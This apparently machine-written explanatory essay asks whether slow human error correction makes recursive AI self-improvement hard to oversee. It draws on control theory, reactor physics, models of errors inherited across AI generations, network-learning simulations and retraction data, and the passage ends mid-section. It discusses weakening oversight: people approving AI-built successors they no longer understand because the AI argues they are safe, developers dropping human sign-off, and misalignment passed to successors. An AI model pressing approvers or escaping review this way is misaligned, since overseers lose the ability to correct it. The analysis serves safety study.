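# Do human institutions correct errors more slowly than computers, and does it matter for self-improving AI?

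## The claim and the terms it uses

Scientific fields, courts, governments and other human institutions make mistakes, and most can find and correct them, though this usually takes years. Someone has to criticise an accepted belief and persuade colleagues, and sometimes the people who hold the belief have to retire first. Computers also make mistakes, and a network can spread one around the world before anyone has read the first complaint, though it can sometimes spread the fix just as fast. Some AI companies are now working towards AI systems that design their own successors. If they succeed, computers may spread mistakes faster than human institutions can catch them. The question is whether this difference in speed is real, and whether it would make AI self-improvement hard to keep on course.

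Nineteenth-century physicians spent decades giving the sick Liebig's meat extract in the belief that it nourished them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike began crashing Windows computers around the world within minutes of its release. The belief about meat extract was slow to spread as well as slow to be corrected, and people withdrew the CrowdStrike update, so the two cases are not a simple contrast between slow humans and fast machines. Comparing them properly requires a few definitions.

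### Errors and the stages of correcting them

An error is a belief, a rule, a piece of code or a learned behaviour that departs from the facts or from what its makers intended. For example, a false belief about diet departs from the facts, while a trading program that buys when its programmers meant it to sell departs from their intentions, even if the purchase makes money. In AI, the match between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend is called alignment, and a system can be badly aligned even when it has its facts right.

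Correction is the whole sequence that follows an error, and it has four stages:

1. Noticing: a person or an automatic test picks up a sign that something is wrong.
2. Agreeing: the people who can act on the sign accept that it points to an error.
3. Repairing: someone produces a better belief, rule, piece of code or behaviour.
4. Spreading the repair: the better version gets to every place the error reached.

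An institution can be quick at one of these stages and slow at another. With a mistaken medical belief, one sceptical chemist may notice the problem early and the repair may only require deleting a sentence, but agreement takes a generation. When a computer crashes every time it starts, nobody needs persuading that something is wrong, but the fourth stage can be slow because the machine cannot download the fix and a technician may have to visit it. An appeal court may take years to hear a case, but its ruling binds lower courts almost at once.

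Human groups are unusual at the second stage because they can shed an error without anyone refuting it or winning over the people who hold it. One way is turnover, the replacement of members through retirement, death, election or hiring. Another is collective memory decay, the decline over time in the attention a community pays to a past event, person or finding. Both can remove a true belief as easily as a false one.

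Correction delay is the time from an error's first effect until a repair exists. It doesn't include the fourth stage, which can be long even when the delay is short. Propagation is the spread of the error to other people, machines, documents or models in the meantime.

A short correction delay does not by itself limit how far an error spreads. Suppose a reference book contains a wrong dose, one reader a week acts on it, and the publisher takes ten years to fix the entry. By then, about 520 people have acted on the error. Now suppose a faulty setting goes out to 10,000 machines a minute and an engineer withdraws it after half an hour. That correction came roughly 175,000 times sooner, but the error still reached 300,000 machines. The speed of correction therefore has to be compared with how fast the error spreads. Delay matters even more when each copy of an error produces further copies.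 If the number doubles every day, a delay of five days leaves 32 copies for each original, and a delay of ten days leaves 1,024.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the same comparison in terms of AI safeguards. They write $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ for the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ for the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The worrying case is

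$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

where the next change arrives before the response to the last one is ready. They are careful about how little follows from the inequality. The restrictions already in force may cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back release until the safeguards catch up. The size of each change matters too, since a stream of trivial changes can outrun its reviewers without harm. They also define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, and immediately warn that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. Even with such a scale, a widening gap could stay within a safe margin for some time, and a constant gap could have been unsafe from the start.

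### Popper and Harari on self-correcting institutions

Self-correction means a system correcting its own errors, whether the system is a scientific field, a government or an AI model. The idea that institutions owe much of their value to it goes back at least to the philosopher Karl Popper, author of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he valued liberal democracies mainly for the freedom they allow and for their ability to correct themselves peacefully over time.

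Popper reached this view by asking a different question. Political philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, a restatement of the book's theory for *The Economist*, asks how to set up a state so that people can remove bad rulers without violence. The best answer he knows of is a majority vote to dismiss the government. He doesn't assume that the majority is usually right, but he values the vote because it lets people reverse mistakes, including their own at the last election.

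He had a similar view of policy. In what he called piecemeal social engineering, reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. If they change many at once, they cannot tell which change caused which effect, so they cannot learn from the result. Planners who silence their critics make this worse because they lose the reports of failure they need. In terms of the four stages, open criticism helps people notice a failure, small reforms keep its cause clear enough for people to agree on, and elections force a repair when the people in charge refuse one.

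This process is slow, and Popper did not think it worked equally well everywhere. He wanted voters to judge the government on election day, which requires them to know whom to blame. Coalitions make that harder, so he preferred two-party systems, where a defeated party has reason to examine itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one party seldom holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress in the United States, so voters there can struggle to assign blame too. Popper also conceded that civil servants are hard, perhaps impossible, to hold to account, so a vote can remove a minister without changing how the department works.

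The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), applies the idea to information networks in general, by which he means anything, from a church to a computer system, that connects many members through shared stories and records. He rejects what he calls the naive view of information, that gathering more of it will in time lead a network to the truth. He thinks a great deal depends on self-correcting mechanisms, such as independent courts and peer-reviewed journals. Scientific disciplines have strong mechanisms of this kind, while the Catholic Church has had weak ones, and he connects such weakness with calamities such as the European witch hunts. According to the Australian Book Review's summary, science corrects itself by repeating experiments and by peer review, and democracies do so because citizens have information and a vote.

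Harari also thinks strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise a network from within, a risk that is easy to miss in Popper. The Catholic Church has outlasted nearly every other institution, and Harari leaves open whether it did so despite its weak mechanisms or because of them. An institution that reopened every question every week would correct errors quickly but might not hold together.

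He writes that computer chips lack many of the limits of living brains and could give the world "despots that never die". This bears on turnover, because if a human group loses some of its errors when the people who hold them die, a system whose members do not die has to lose its errors in some other way. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* considers the reply that AI systems learn and so should correct themselves. The reviewer doubts they would if AI replaced every other source of information, because nothing would be left to show the system what it does not know.

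### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of machines that design better machines is usually associated with the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from this passage. Getting from better machines to an explosion requires an assumption that Good's definition does not supply, which is that the machines' ability to find further improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

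Recursive self-improvement is the process Good described, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The term applies whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. A generation is one round of this process, from a model to the successor it helps to build. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the process can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite its own code.

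That last condition separates weak from strong self-improvement, which look alike from outside. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt this distinction in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. A weakly self-improving system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and its gains shrink over time. A strongly self-improving system gets better at improving. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

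The distinction that matters more for correction is how much of the work people still do. At one end, AI speeds up human researchers by writing code, running experiments and proposing algorithms, while people choose the aims and decide what to keep. This is already happening, and one measure of it is Anthropic's figures on how much of its code its Claude models write. At the other end, AI builds its successor unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for that end, a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more plainly, that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement."

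Conitzer tested a toy version of the unaided case. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, with no real guidance on how. It trained one, and when he asked for improvements, it tried various ones with some apparent success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it. This is decent evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps without help, but much weaker evidence that it can find the ideas needed to build a better successor.

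Most of the hard cases lie between the two ends. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the group soon found that it had to define the term. In one possible case, the AI does everything except obtain hardware, and people approve each step. Conitzer worries that at some point they will stop understanding what they approve, and approve it anyway because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a program has marked the defendant as high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, he doubts that people would overrule a far more capable one on an unfamiliar question. Human approval of each generation would then be weak evidence that anyone had checked it.

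### The argument

The claim that speed makes self-improving AI hard to correct rests on four premises:

1. Human institutions correct errors slowly.
2. Automated systems spread errors faster than anyone corrects them.
3. AI systems pass errors on to the successors they build.
4. The errors that matter most still need human judgement to catch.

The conclusion is that self-improvement can go off course before anyone can correct it.

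The first premise is about institutions as they are, and some of their slowness is deliberate. In a passage that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic observes that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". The second premise compares two rates, so supporting it requires evidence that an error spread faster than it was corrected, not just that it spread quickly.

The number of generations matters mainly because of the third premise, that successors inherit errors. A model could pass an error to its successor by writing training data for it, writing the code that trains it, or designing the tests it must pass. Suppose people need eighteen months to notice a flaw, agree on it and repair it. If a generation takes six months, the flaw could pass through three successors in that time. If a generation takes one month, it could pass through eighteen, and people would have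 to repair all of them along with whatever they built.

The concern that copies degrade predates the software. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work Zhang and colleagues build on, supposed that machines below some critical level of complexity could only make simpler machines, while those above it could make more complex ones. The argument from speed doesn't depend on either outcome in pure form, because the troubling case is a successor that is more capable than its parent but has kept the parent's mistake.

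The fourth premise is that external checks miss the most important errors, especially errors about what people want. An external check is a test of a system's work that the system cannot alter, such as a proof checker or a physical measurement. This premise connects the other three to human speed, because if automatic checks could catch every important error, they could run as fast as the process they were checking, and slow institutions would matter much less. Using more AI systems as reviewers may not catch these errors either, because the reviewers may have correlated errors, which are mistakes that several checkers share. Adding checkers of the same kind catches few more of these mistakes.

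Conitzer gives two reasons why people might drop out of the process even if the AI tries to keep them informed: the process may run too fast for them, or the judgements may become too complex. Slowing the process can help with the first problem but not the second, because extra time doesn't help people make judgements that are beyond their ability.

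## Mathematical models of delayed correction and of learning communities

The argument from speed compares how fast an error grows with how long people take to correct it. Engineers have studied this comparison for decades, because the controls that steady an aircraft or a reactor always act slightly late. Their mathematics gives an exact condition under which late correction fails. That condition rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI, so the derivation matters as much as the result.

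### An error that grows during the delay

Let $x(t)$ be the size of an error at time $t$. Suppose that it grows in proportion to its size, as a rumour does when each person who hears it repeats it, and that people correct it in proportion to the size it had some time ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the error changes. The term $r\,x(t)$ is the error's growth. If $r$ is 0.1 a month, an error left alone grows by about a tenth each month. The term $k\,x(t-\tau)$ is the correction, where $k$ is its strength and $\tau$ is the correction delay, so people respond today to the error as it was a time $\tau$ ago.

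Without a delay, the equation reduces to $dx/dt = (r-k)\,x$, and any correction with $k$ greater than $r$ shrinks the error. With a delay, a correction can also be too strong. For example, when a shower is at the end of a long pipe, a bather who finds the water cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change and turns it further, and half a minute later the water is too hot.

A short calculation shows how much room remains between too weak and too strong. If the error changes slowly, its size $\tau$ ago was roughly its present size minus $\tau$ times its rate of change, or $x(t-\tau) \approx x(t) - \tau\,dx/dt$. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

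$$(1 - k\tau)\,\frac{dx}{dt} = (r - k)\,x$$

For the error to shrink, $k$ has to be greater than $r$, which makes the right-hand side negative, and $k\tau$ has to be less than 1, which keeps the bracket on the left positive. So $k$ must lie between $r$ and $1/\tau$. Such a $k$ exists only if

$$r\tau < 1$$

The exact solution permits somewhat stronger corrections than $1/\tau$, but it gives the same limit on the delay. Once $r\tau$ reaches 1, no value of $k$ makes the error die out. The error keeps growing if the correction is weak, and swings back and forth by increasing amounts if it is strong.

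An error that grows at rate $r$ doubles every $0.693/r$, so correction can control it only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. Control therefore depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. An institution that takes ten years to respond can control an error that doubles every twenty years, but an automatic monitor that takes an hour cannot control one that doubles every ten minutes.

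Estimates of AI progress provide a doubling time to illustrate the arithmetic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. An error that doubled as fast would need a response within about 5.2 months. This is only an illustration, because the doubling time describes what AI can do, and nobody has measured errors growing at that rate.

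The practical limit on the delay is shorter than 5.2 months, because the range of workable corrections becomes very narrow before the delay reaches that point. In this example, with a delay of one month, any $k$ between 0.19 and 1.45 a month works. At three months the upper end falls to 0.41. At five months $k$ must lie between 0.193 and 0.204, a range about 6% wide, and no legislature or safety team can tune its response that finely.

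There is a large exception for errors that cannot be negative, such as a count of faulty files. When the equation produces swings, $x$ goes negative, which means an error in the opposite direction. That is possible for a safety rule, which can be too lax one year and too strict the next, but not for a count of files. Suppose the number of faulty files doubles every 3.6 months and the delay is six months, well past the limit. The number more than triples during the delay, but if people then delete files with a strength of 0.53 a month or more, they clear all of them within another six months. For errors of this kind, delay makes correction harder but not impossible, provided that people can delete files fast enough.

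### What better controllers can do

Responding in proportion to an old measurement is about the crudest form of control. A better controller also takes account of trends and its own recent actions. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) studied a broad standard class of controllers, those whose rules stay the same over time and whose response to two disturbances together is the sum of their responses to each. They proved that if a system's deviations grow exponentially on their own, there is a limit to the delay that even the best controller in this class can tolerate. As Ringh (2018) states the result, the delay can be at most $2/p$, where $p$ is the growth rate. That is twice the limit for simple proportional correction, or about 10.4 months in the example above. A designer can get as close to this limit as desired if the system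 has no other awkward features, but Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to show this is not meant to be practical.

The ceiling applies to a controller that must handle every delay from zero up to the limit without knowing which it faces. It does not apply to controllers whose rules change over time, as earlier work cited in the paper had shown, or to a controller that knows its delay exactly. That controller takes the last measured error, adds the growth expected since then, subtracts the expected effect of its own recent corrections, and acts on the result. If this estimate of the current error is perfect, the delay no longer limits control.

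Forecasts are imperfect. A new disturbance that arrives just after the last measurement keeps growing until the next response, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months and a delay of a year, it will grow to ten times its original size. Prediction still weakens the argument from speed. A government that writes rules this year for the models it expects next year is forecasting, however roughly, so the condition $r\tau < 1$ doesn't apply to it in the same way as to someone who only reacts.

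The control engineer Gunter Stein was more interested in controllers that are only just adequate in theory. His 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published as an article in Stein (2003), illustrates the difficulty with balancing a broomstick on the hand. A long stick is easy to balance, a short one is harder, and a very short one is impossible. A tipping stick falls away from vertical at a rate of $\sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $L$ is the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster. Human hands and eyes can follow movements of up to about two cycles a second, and Stein calculates that control gets sharply worse when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

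He explains this with a result that the engineer Hendrik Bode pioneered. Let $s$ be the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller running, as a fraction of its effect without one, and let $\omega$ be the disturbance's frequency. For a system with a single growing motion of rate $p$,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|s(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi p$$

The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Since the total is fixed and positive, every controller amplifies some disturbances, and overall it amplifies more than it suppresses. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. The total is larger for systems that grow faster, and real hardware responds reliably over only a limited range of frequencies, which leaves the designer few frequencies over which to spread the amplification.

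The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was hard to stabilize. At some speeds, without correction, its nose would swing away from level at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as a one-foot stick falls. Its computers and airframe could follow commands reliably only up to about 40 radians per second. Several design teams tried and failed to find a controller with the standard safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because it received a special exemption. Stein drew from this a rule of thumb that the controls should be at least ten times as fast as the instability. For an error that doubles every 3.6 months, the rule would require a correction process that can follow changes over about sixteen days. This is much stricter than 5.2 months, but a rule for aircraft is only a rough guide to institutions.

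Stein's other main point is that any real controller has limited force. If people can remove errors at a rate of at most $U$, the error $x$ shrinks only while its growth $r\,x$ is less than $U$. Once $x$ exceeds $U/r$, they can't bring it back down, even with no delay. For example, if reviewers can fix at most 100 faults a month and faults double every 3.6 months, the reviewers can't catch up once the backlog exceeds about 520. This limit brings back much of the problem that countable errors seemed to avoid, because a delay gives the backlog time to grow past $U/r$.

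### Delayed neutrons and AI development

People manage to control nuclear reactors slowly, even though the chain reaction inside is very fast. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms. In a worked example from the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), the time from one round of splitting to the next is 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works through a case at about this pace in which each round has 1.2% more neutrons than the last. Counting prompt neutrons alone, power would rise more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth.

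Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, when fragments of the split atoms decay. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from the same Department of Energy handbook, sorts the decaying fragments into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. The average wait is 12.5 seconds, so the average time between rounds becomes

$$0.9935 \times 0.00005 + 0.0065 \times 12.5 \approx 0.081 \text{ seconds}$$

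This is about 1,600 times as long as it would be with prompt neutrons alone. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on a Canadian reactor design, gives slightly different figures. With an excess of 0.05% a round, power would grow by half in less than a second at the text's prompt time of 0.001 seconds, but in more than a minute at its average time of 0.085 seconds.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. Operators keep a reactor slightly short of sustaining itself on prompt neutrons alone, so each round has to wait for the delayed ones. If the excess rises above the delayed share, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, a state engineers call prompt critical. The IAEA's 1.2% is well above that threshold. The threshold depends on the fuel, and for plutonium-239 it is 0.21%, about a third of the figure for uranium-235.

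Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, argues that AI development stays governable for the same reason. Training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip plant takes three to four years, and building its power supply takes longer. Developers can also require a person to sign off on changes to what a system must do or what it may access. These delays keep the pace slow enough for institutions to respond. Pesce admits they are not permanent. Researchers are working on systems that improve while in use, which would remove the wait for a training run, and a company that drops human sign-off can outpace one that keeps it. He looks to insurers to keep the delays in place.

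The one helpful point in the comparison is that a small, slow part can set the pace of a whole process. But it does so only if the process can't continue without it, and Pesce's list of delays doesn't establish this for AI. Waiting for a chip plant delays only the improvements that need more chips. If developers can find enough improvements using the chips they already own, the process could speed up before the plant is finished. Nobody can yet measure whether AI progress would stall without its slow steps, which is the equivalent of asking whether a reactor is prompt critical.

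Long training runs also differ from delayed neutrons in what they slow. Delayed neutrons slow the growth of a reactor's power, which is what operators need to control. Long training runs delay more capable models, but a flaw in a model already in use can still reach millions of people before the next run. Reactor operators have instruments that show the power level continuously, but AI developers have no such instrument for alignment, so extra months help only if someone notices the problem in that time.

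Pesce and *CANDU Fundamentals* both attribute the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 to a reactor going prompt critical, but Stein gives a different explanation. From the recorded rise in power, he estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about the rate at which a ten-foot broomstick tips over, and a broomstick that long is not hard to balance. But the control rods moved too slowly and had too little effect, and the operators had switched off several automatic shutdown circuits to run a test. He argues that if those circuits had stayed on, there would have been time to shut the reactor down even late in the sequence. His account fits Pesce's worry about people removing safeguards that are in their way better than it fits the idea that the process was simply too fast for anyone to control.

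### Errors passed from one generation to the next

The equation with a delay treats growth as continuous, but an AI system that builds its successor passes on its errors in steps. The following toy model counts generations instead of months. All its numbers are invented. Let $e_n$ be the amount of error in generation $n$:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,(1-c)\,e_n + m$$

Here $c$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch and repair before the model builds its successor. Amplification, $a$, is the amount of error that each uncaught unit of error produces in the successor. It is 1 if the successor copies the error, and more than 1 if, say, a flawed test lets several new flaws through. Each generation also adds an amount $m$ of new error, unrelated to the old.

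If $a(1-c)$ is below 1, the total settles at $m/(1-a(1-c))$. Otherwise, it grows without limit. With an amplification of 1.5, the total stays bounded as long as reviewers catch more than a third of the errors in each generation.

Speed comes in through $c$. Suppose reviewers find errors at a steady rate $\rho$, so that each remaining error has the same chance of discovery in any given week. In a generation that lasts $T$ months they catch

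$$c = 1 - e^{-\rho T}$$

When generations are shorter, reviewers have less time and find fewer errors. The table uses $a = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$ a month. Its last column gives the discovery rate that reviewers would have to exceed to keep errors bounded.

| Length of generation | Share caught | Factor $a(1-c)$ | Discovery rate to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 45% | 0.82 | 0.07 a month |
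| 4 months | 33% | 1.01 | 0.10 a month |
| 2 months | 18% | 1.23 | 0.20 a month |
| 1 month | 10% | 1.36 | 0.41 a month |

The same reviewers, working equally well, succeed when each generation lasts six months but fail when it lasts two. Over two years, starting from no errors, the six-month schedule goes through four generations and ends with errors of about $3m$, while the two-month schedule goes through twelve and ends with about $47m$.

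In this model, the length of a generation doesn't matter as long as checking speeds up in proportion to development. Suppose the discovery rate triples when a generation shortens from six months to two. Then $\rho T$ stays at 0.6, reviewers still catch 45% of errors per generation, and the factor stays at 0.82. Automatic checks can plausibly speed up this way. Pesce's example is the proof checker, a small program that tests each step of a mathematical proof.

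A single value of $c$ can't represent a check that catches some kinds of error better than others. Suppose a fast automatic check catches 90% of coding mistakes and none of the mistakes about what people want. With $a = 1.5$, the factor per generation is 0.15 for coding mistakes, which hardly accumulate, and 1.5 for mistakes about what people want, so one of those becomes about 130 over twelve generations. Pesce accepts a version of this limit, since a proof shows only that work meets its specification, and someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

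The model also depends heavily on the assumption that amplification is the same however short the generation. A two-month generation probably changes less than a six-month one, so it may amplify errors less. If amplification builds up with time at a rate $g$, then $a = e^{gT}$ and the factor becomes $e^{(g-\rho)T}$, which is below 1 whenever $\rho$ exceeds $g$, whatever the length of the generation. An amplification of 1.5 per six months gives a $g$ of about 0.07 a month, so reviewers working at 0.1 a month would keep errors bounded with either two-month or six-month generations. The danger of short generations therefore depends on whether the handover from a model to its successor itself amplifies errors, or whether amplification depends only on the amount of work between handovers. The toy model is not enough to settle this, but experiments on errors passed from one model to the next are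 relevant.

### When scientists learn more by sharing less

In the models so far, the people making corrections know which direction to correct in. Scientists often don't, because they are still finding out which of two beliefs is wrong. Speed can then do a different kind of harm, because scientists may settle the question before the evidence is good enough.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives an example with four medical researchers. They have an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. When the four share their results,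 even the most optimistic drops to 0.46. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake. With Zollman's numbers, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another test.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in different networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one researcher at the centre also exchanges results with everybody, and in a complete network everybody sees everything. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle reached the truth most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. He found the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of three to six people. In a sparse network, misleading results reach only a few researchers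 at first, so someone usually keeps testing the better option long enough to show that it is better.

This suggests that slow human communities may have an advantage over tightly connected machines, but only a narrow one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that sharing less helped only when the question was hard and the data were scarce. Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the better rate to 0.51 cut the cycle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 0.525 or above the advantage vanished. It also shrank with larger groups and with more trials per round.

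The delay could be very long. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the truth in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in every run, a gain of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds on average. If a round took a week, that would be 38 years instead of less than five months, and a growing error would do a great deal of damage in that time.

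Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that communities have better ways to avoid settling too early. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or everyone can agree to require more data before reaching a verdict. Both measures keep options open without hiding good evidence from anyone. In a related model where researchers often try the option they think is worse, full sharing of evidence does better. Better-connected networks also do better in another variant, which includes participants who only want to win others over to their view.

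The public's beliefs may follow a different pattern from scientists' beliefs. In the model in *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake*, unbiased members of the public are less likely to favour the correct theory when scientists are highly connected, while biased members are most likely to favour it when scientists are moderately connected.

None of these simulations shows how often real communities are in the difficult range. They assume that everyone reports honestly and that evidence keeps coming as long as somebody tests the new option. Zollman also assumes that researchers already know the old option's success rate and the few possible rates for the new one. The mechanism is still plausible for AI. A developer that pools all its systems' results and updates every copy together has something close to a complete network, so an unlucky batch of results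 could make every copy drop a good method at once. The developer could guard against this by having a few copies keep testing rejected methods, which would use some computing time and cause hardly any delay.

### Turnover in March's model

A group can preserve different opinions by sharing less or by bringing in new people. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simple simulation of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organisation also has an official code of rules and accepted views, which starts with no opinion on any fact.

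In each period, when a member's view differs from the code's, the member adopts the code's view with a probability that March calls the socialisation rate, provided the code has a view. The code also moves towards the majority opinion of the members who are right about more facts than it is. Nobody observes reality directly, so all improvement comes from copying, and people copy false beliefs along with true ones. Eventually the members and the code agree on everything, including any false beliefs, and learning stops.

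March found that organisations end up with more knowledge when members are slow to adopt the code. Quick learners bring their beliefs into line with the code before those beliefs can improve it. A mixture of quick and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed more of the new knowledge, but the quick ones got more of the benefit, so individuals had little reason to be slow.

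Turnover has a similar effect. March replaced random members with newcomers who held random beliefs and therefore knew less on average than the people they replaced. When members learned slowly, turnover only did harm. When they learned quickly, moderate turnover improved the organisation's code of rules, because a few newcomers happened to be right where everyone else was wrong. Members' average knowledge still fell as turnover rose.

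Turnover helped most when the facts could change. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy first rose and then fell back to chance, because by then everybody agreed, even when the facts changed. When each member had a 10% chance of replacement per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation with more features of real organisations, also reports that a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from learning the code too quickly.

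March's result depends on who the newcomers are. In his model they hold random beliefs, and he notes that recruits who already resembled the organization's code would be much less useful. An AI successor that learns from its predecessor's output may be like those recruits. Replacing one model with the next would then bring little of the benefit March found in turnover. A developer could train successors on more varied material, but random beliefs, which are easy to add to a simulation, would make a product worse.

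The model also assumes, generously, that an organisation can identify the members who are right about more facts than its code is. The code learns only from these members, and March doesn't explain how the organisation would find them. Sales figures or experimental results might help in some fields. Without such feedback, newcomers bring in mistakes as readily as truths, and the organisation can't tell which to keep. Finding out how turnover works in practice requires studies of real communities.

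## Studies of how long human communities take to correct errors

Error correction is easier to time in science than in any other human institution, because papers, citations and retractions all carry dates. Researchers can use these dates to test the argument's first premise, that human institutions correct errors slowly.

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The paper usually stays online, marked as retracted. The time from publication to retraction covers the first three stages of correction: someone notices a problem, the editors agree that it is serious, and the journal retracts the paper. The fourth stage is getting the correction to people who use the paper, and citations after the retraction show how well that went.

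### From publication to retraction

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) covers 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. Journals took an average of 918 days, or about two and a half years, to retract each one. The shortest delay was one day and the longest almost twelve years. The data stop in 2024, so they leave out any articles from those years that journals retracted later, and the full average must be somewhat longer.

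Retraction delays differ widely between publishers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions. The median delay was 41 days at IEEE (an engineering society), 558 days at Elsevier, 940 at Wiley and 1,568 at PLoS (an open-access publisher). The longest median is 38 times the shortest, although people make the decision at all four publishers. Procedures and the type of problem therefore seem to matter a great deal, so one cannot represent "human speed" by a single number in the equations for delayed correction.

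Retractions are also a rough measure of error. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined the reasons journals gave for about 12,700 retractions. Journals cited errors or unreliable results in only 27% of the notices. They also cited manipulated peer review or fabricated manuscripts (22%), image problems (17%) and plagiarism (11%), and sometimes gave several reasons for one retraction. A plagiarised paper can be accurate, so part of the measured delay is the time journals take to deal with misconduct.

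A bigger difficulty is that an error nobody finds has no delay to measure. Elsevier has retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers. Yet *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports that when three large projects repeated experiments from leading journals, they got the original result for only 39% of experiments in psychology, 61% in economics and 62% from *Nature* and *Science*. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, and journals don't usually retract honest mistakes of this kind. But the gap is wide enough that retractions probably cover only a small part of the errors in print. If journals retract fewer than half of the papers that are wrong, the median time to retraction for all wrong papers is infinite, even if the average for retracted ones is two and a half years.

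A publisher's retraction record can reveal very little about the errors in its papers, and the computing society ACM is an example. Its digital library dates from 1997, but its first retraction came in 2020. ACM very probably published papers in those 23 years that deserved retraction. Of its 354 retractions, 98.3% relate to one incident. Oppenlaender notes that ACM calls its own threshold for retraction "extremely high" and keeps removed works in an archive that outsiders cannot inspect.

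Sometimes an author has noticed an error in a published paper, but readers have no way of knowing. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in findings they had published. By April 2020, other researchers had cited the affected papers 1,559 times, including 740 citations of one paper.

The records also omit quick corrections, such as when a colleague spots a mistake in the laboratory or a reviewer catches one before publication. Retraction delays describe only the errors that got past these faster checks, so they don't measure how long people take to correct mistakes in general.

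### Citations after a retraction

Retraction notices often fail to reach people who keep using a paper. In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, only 5.4% of the passages that cite a paper after its retraction mention the retraction, according to figures in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

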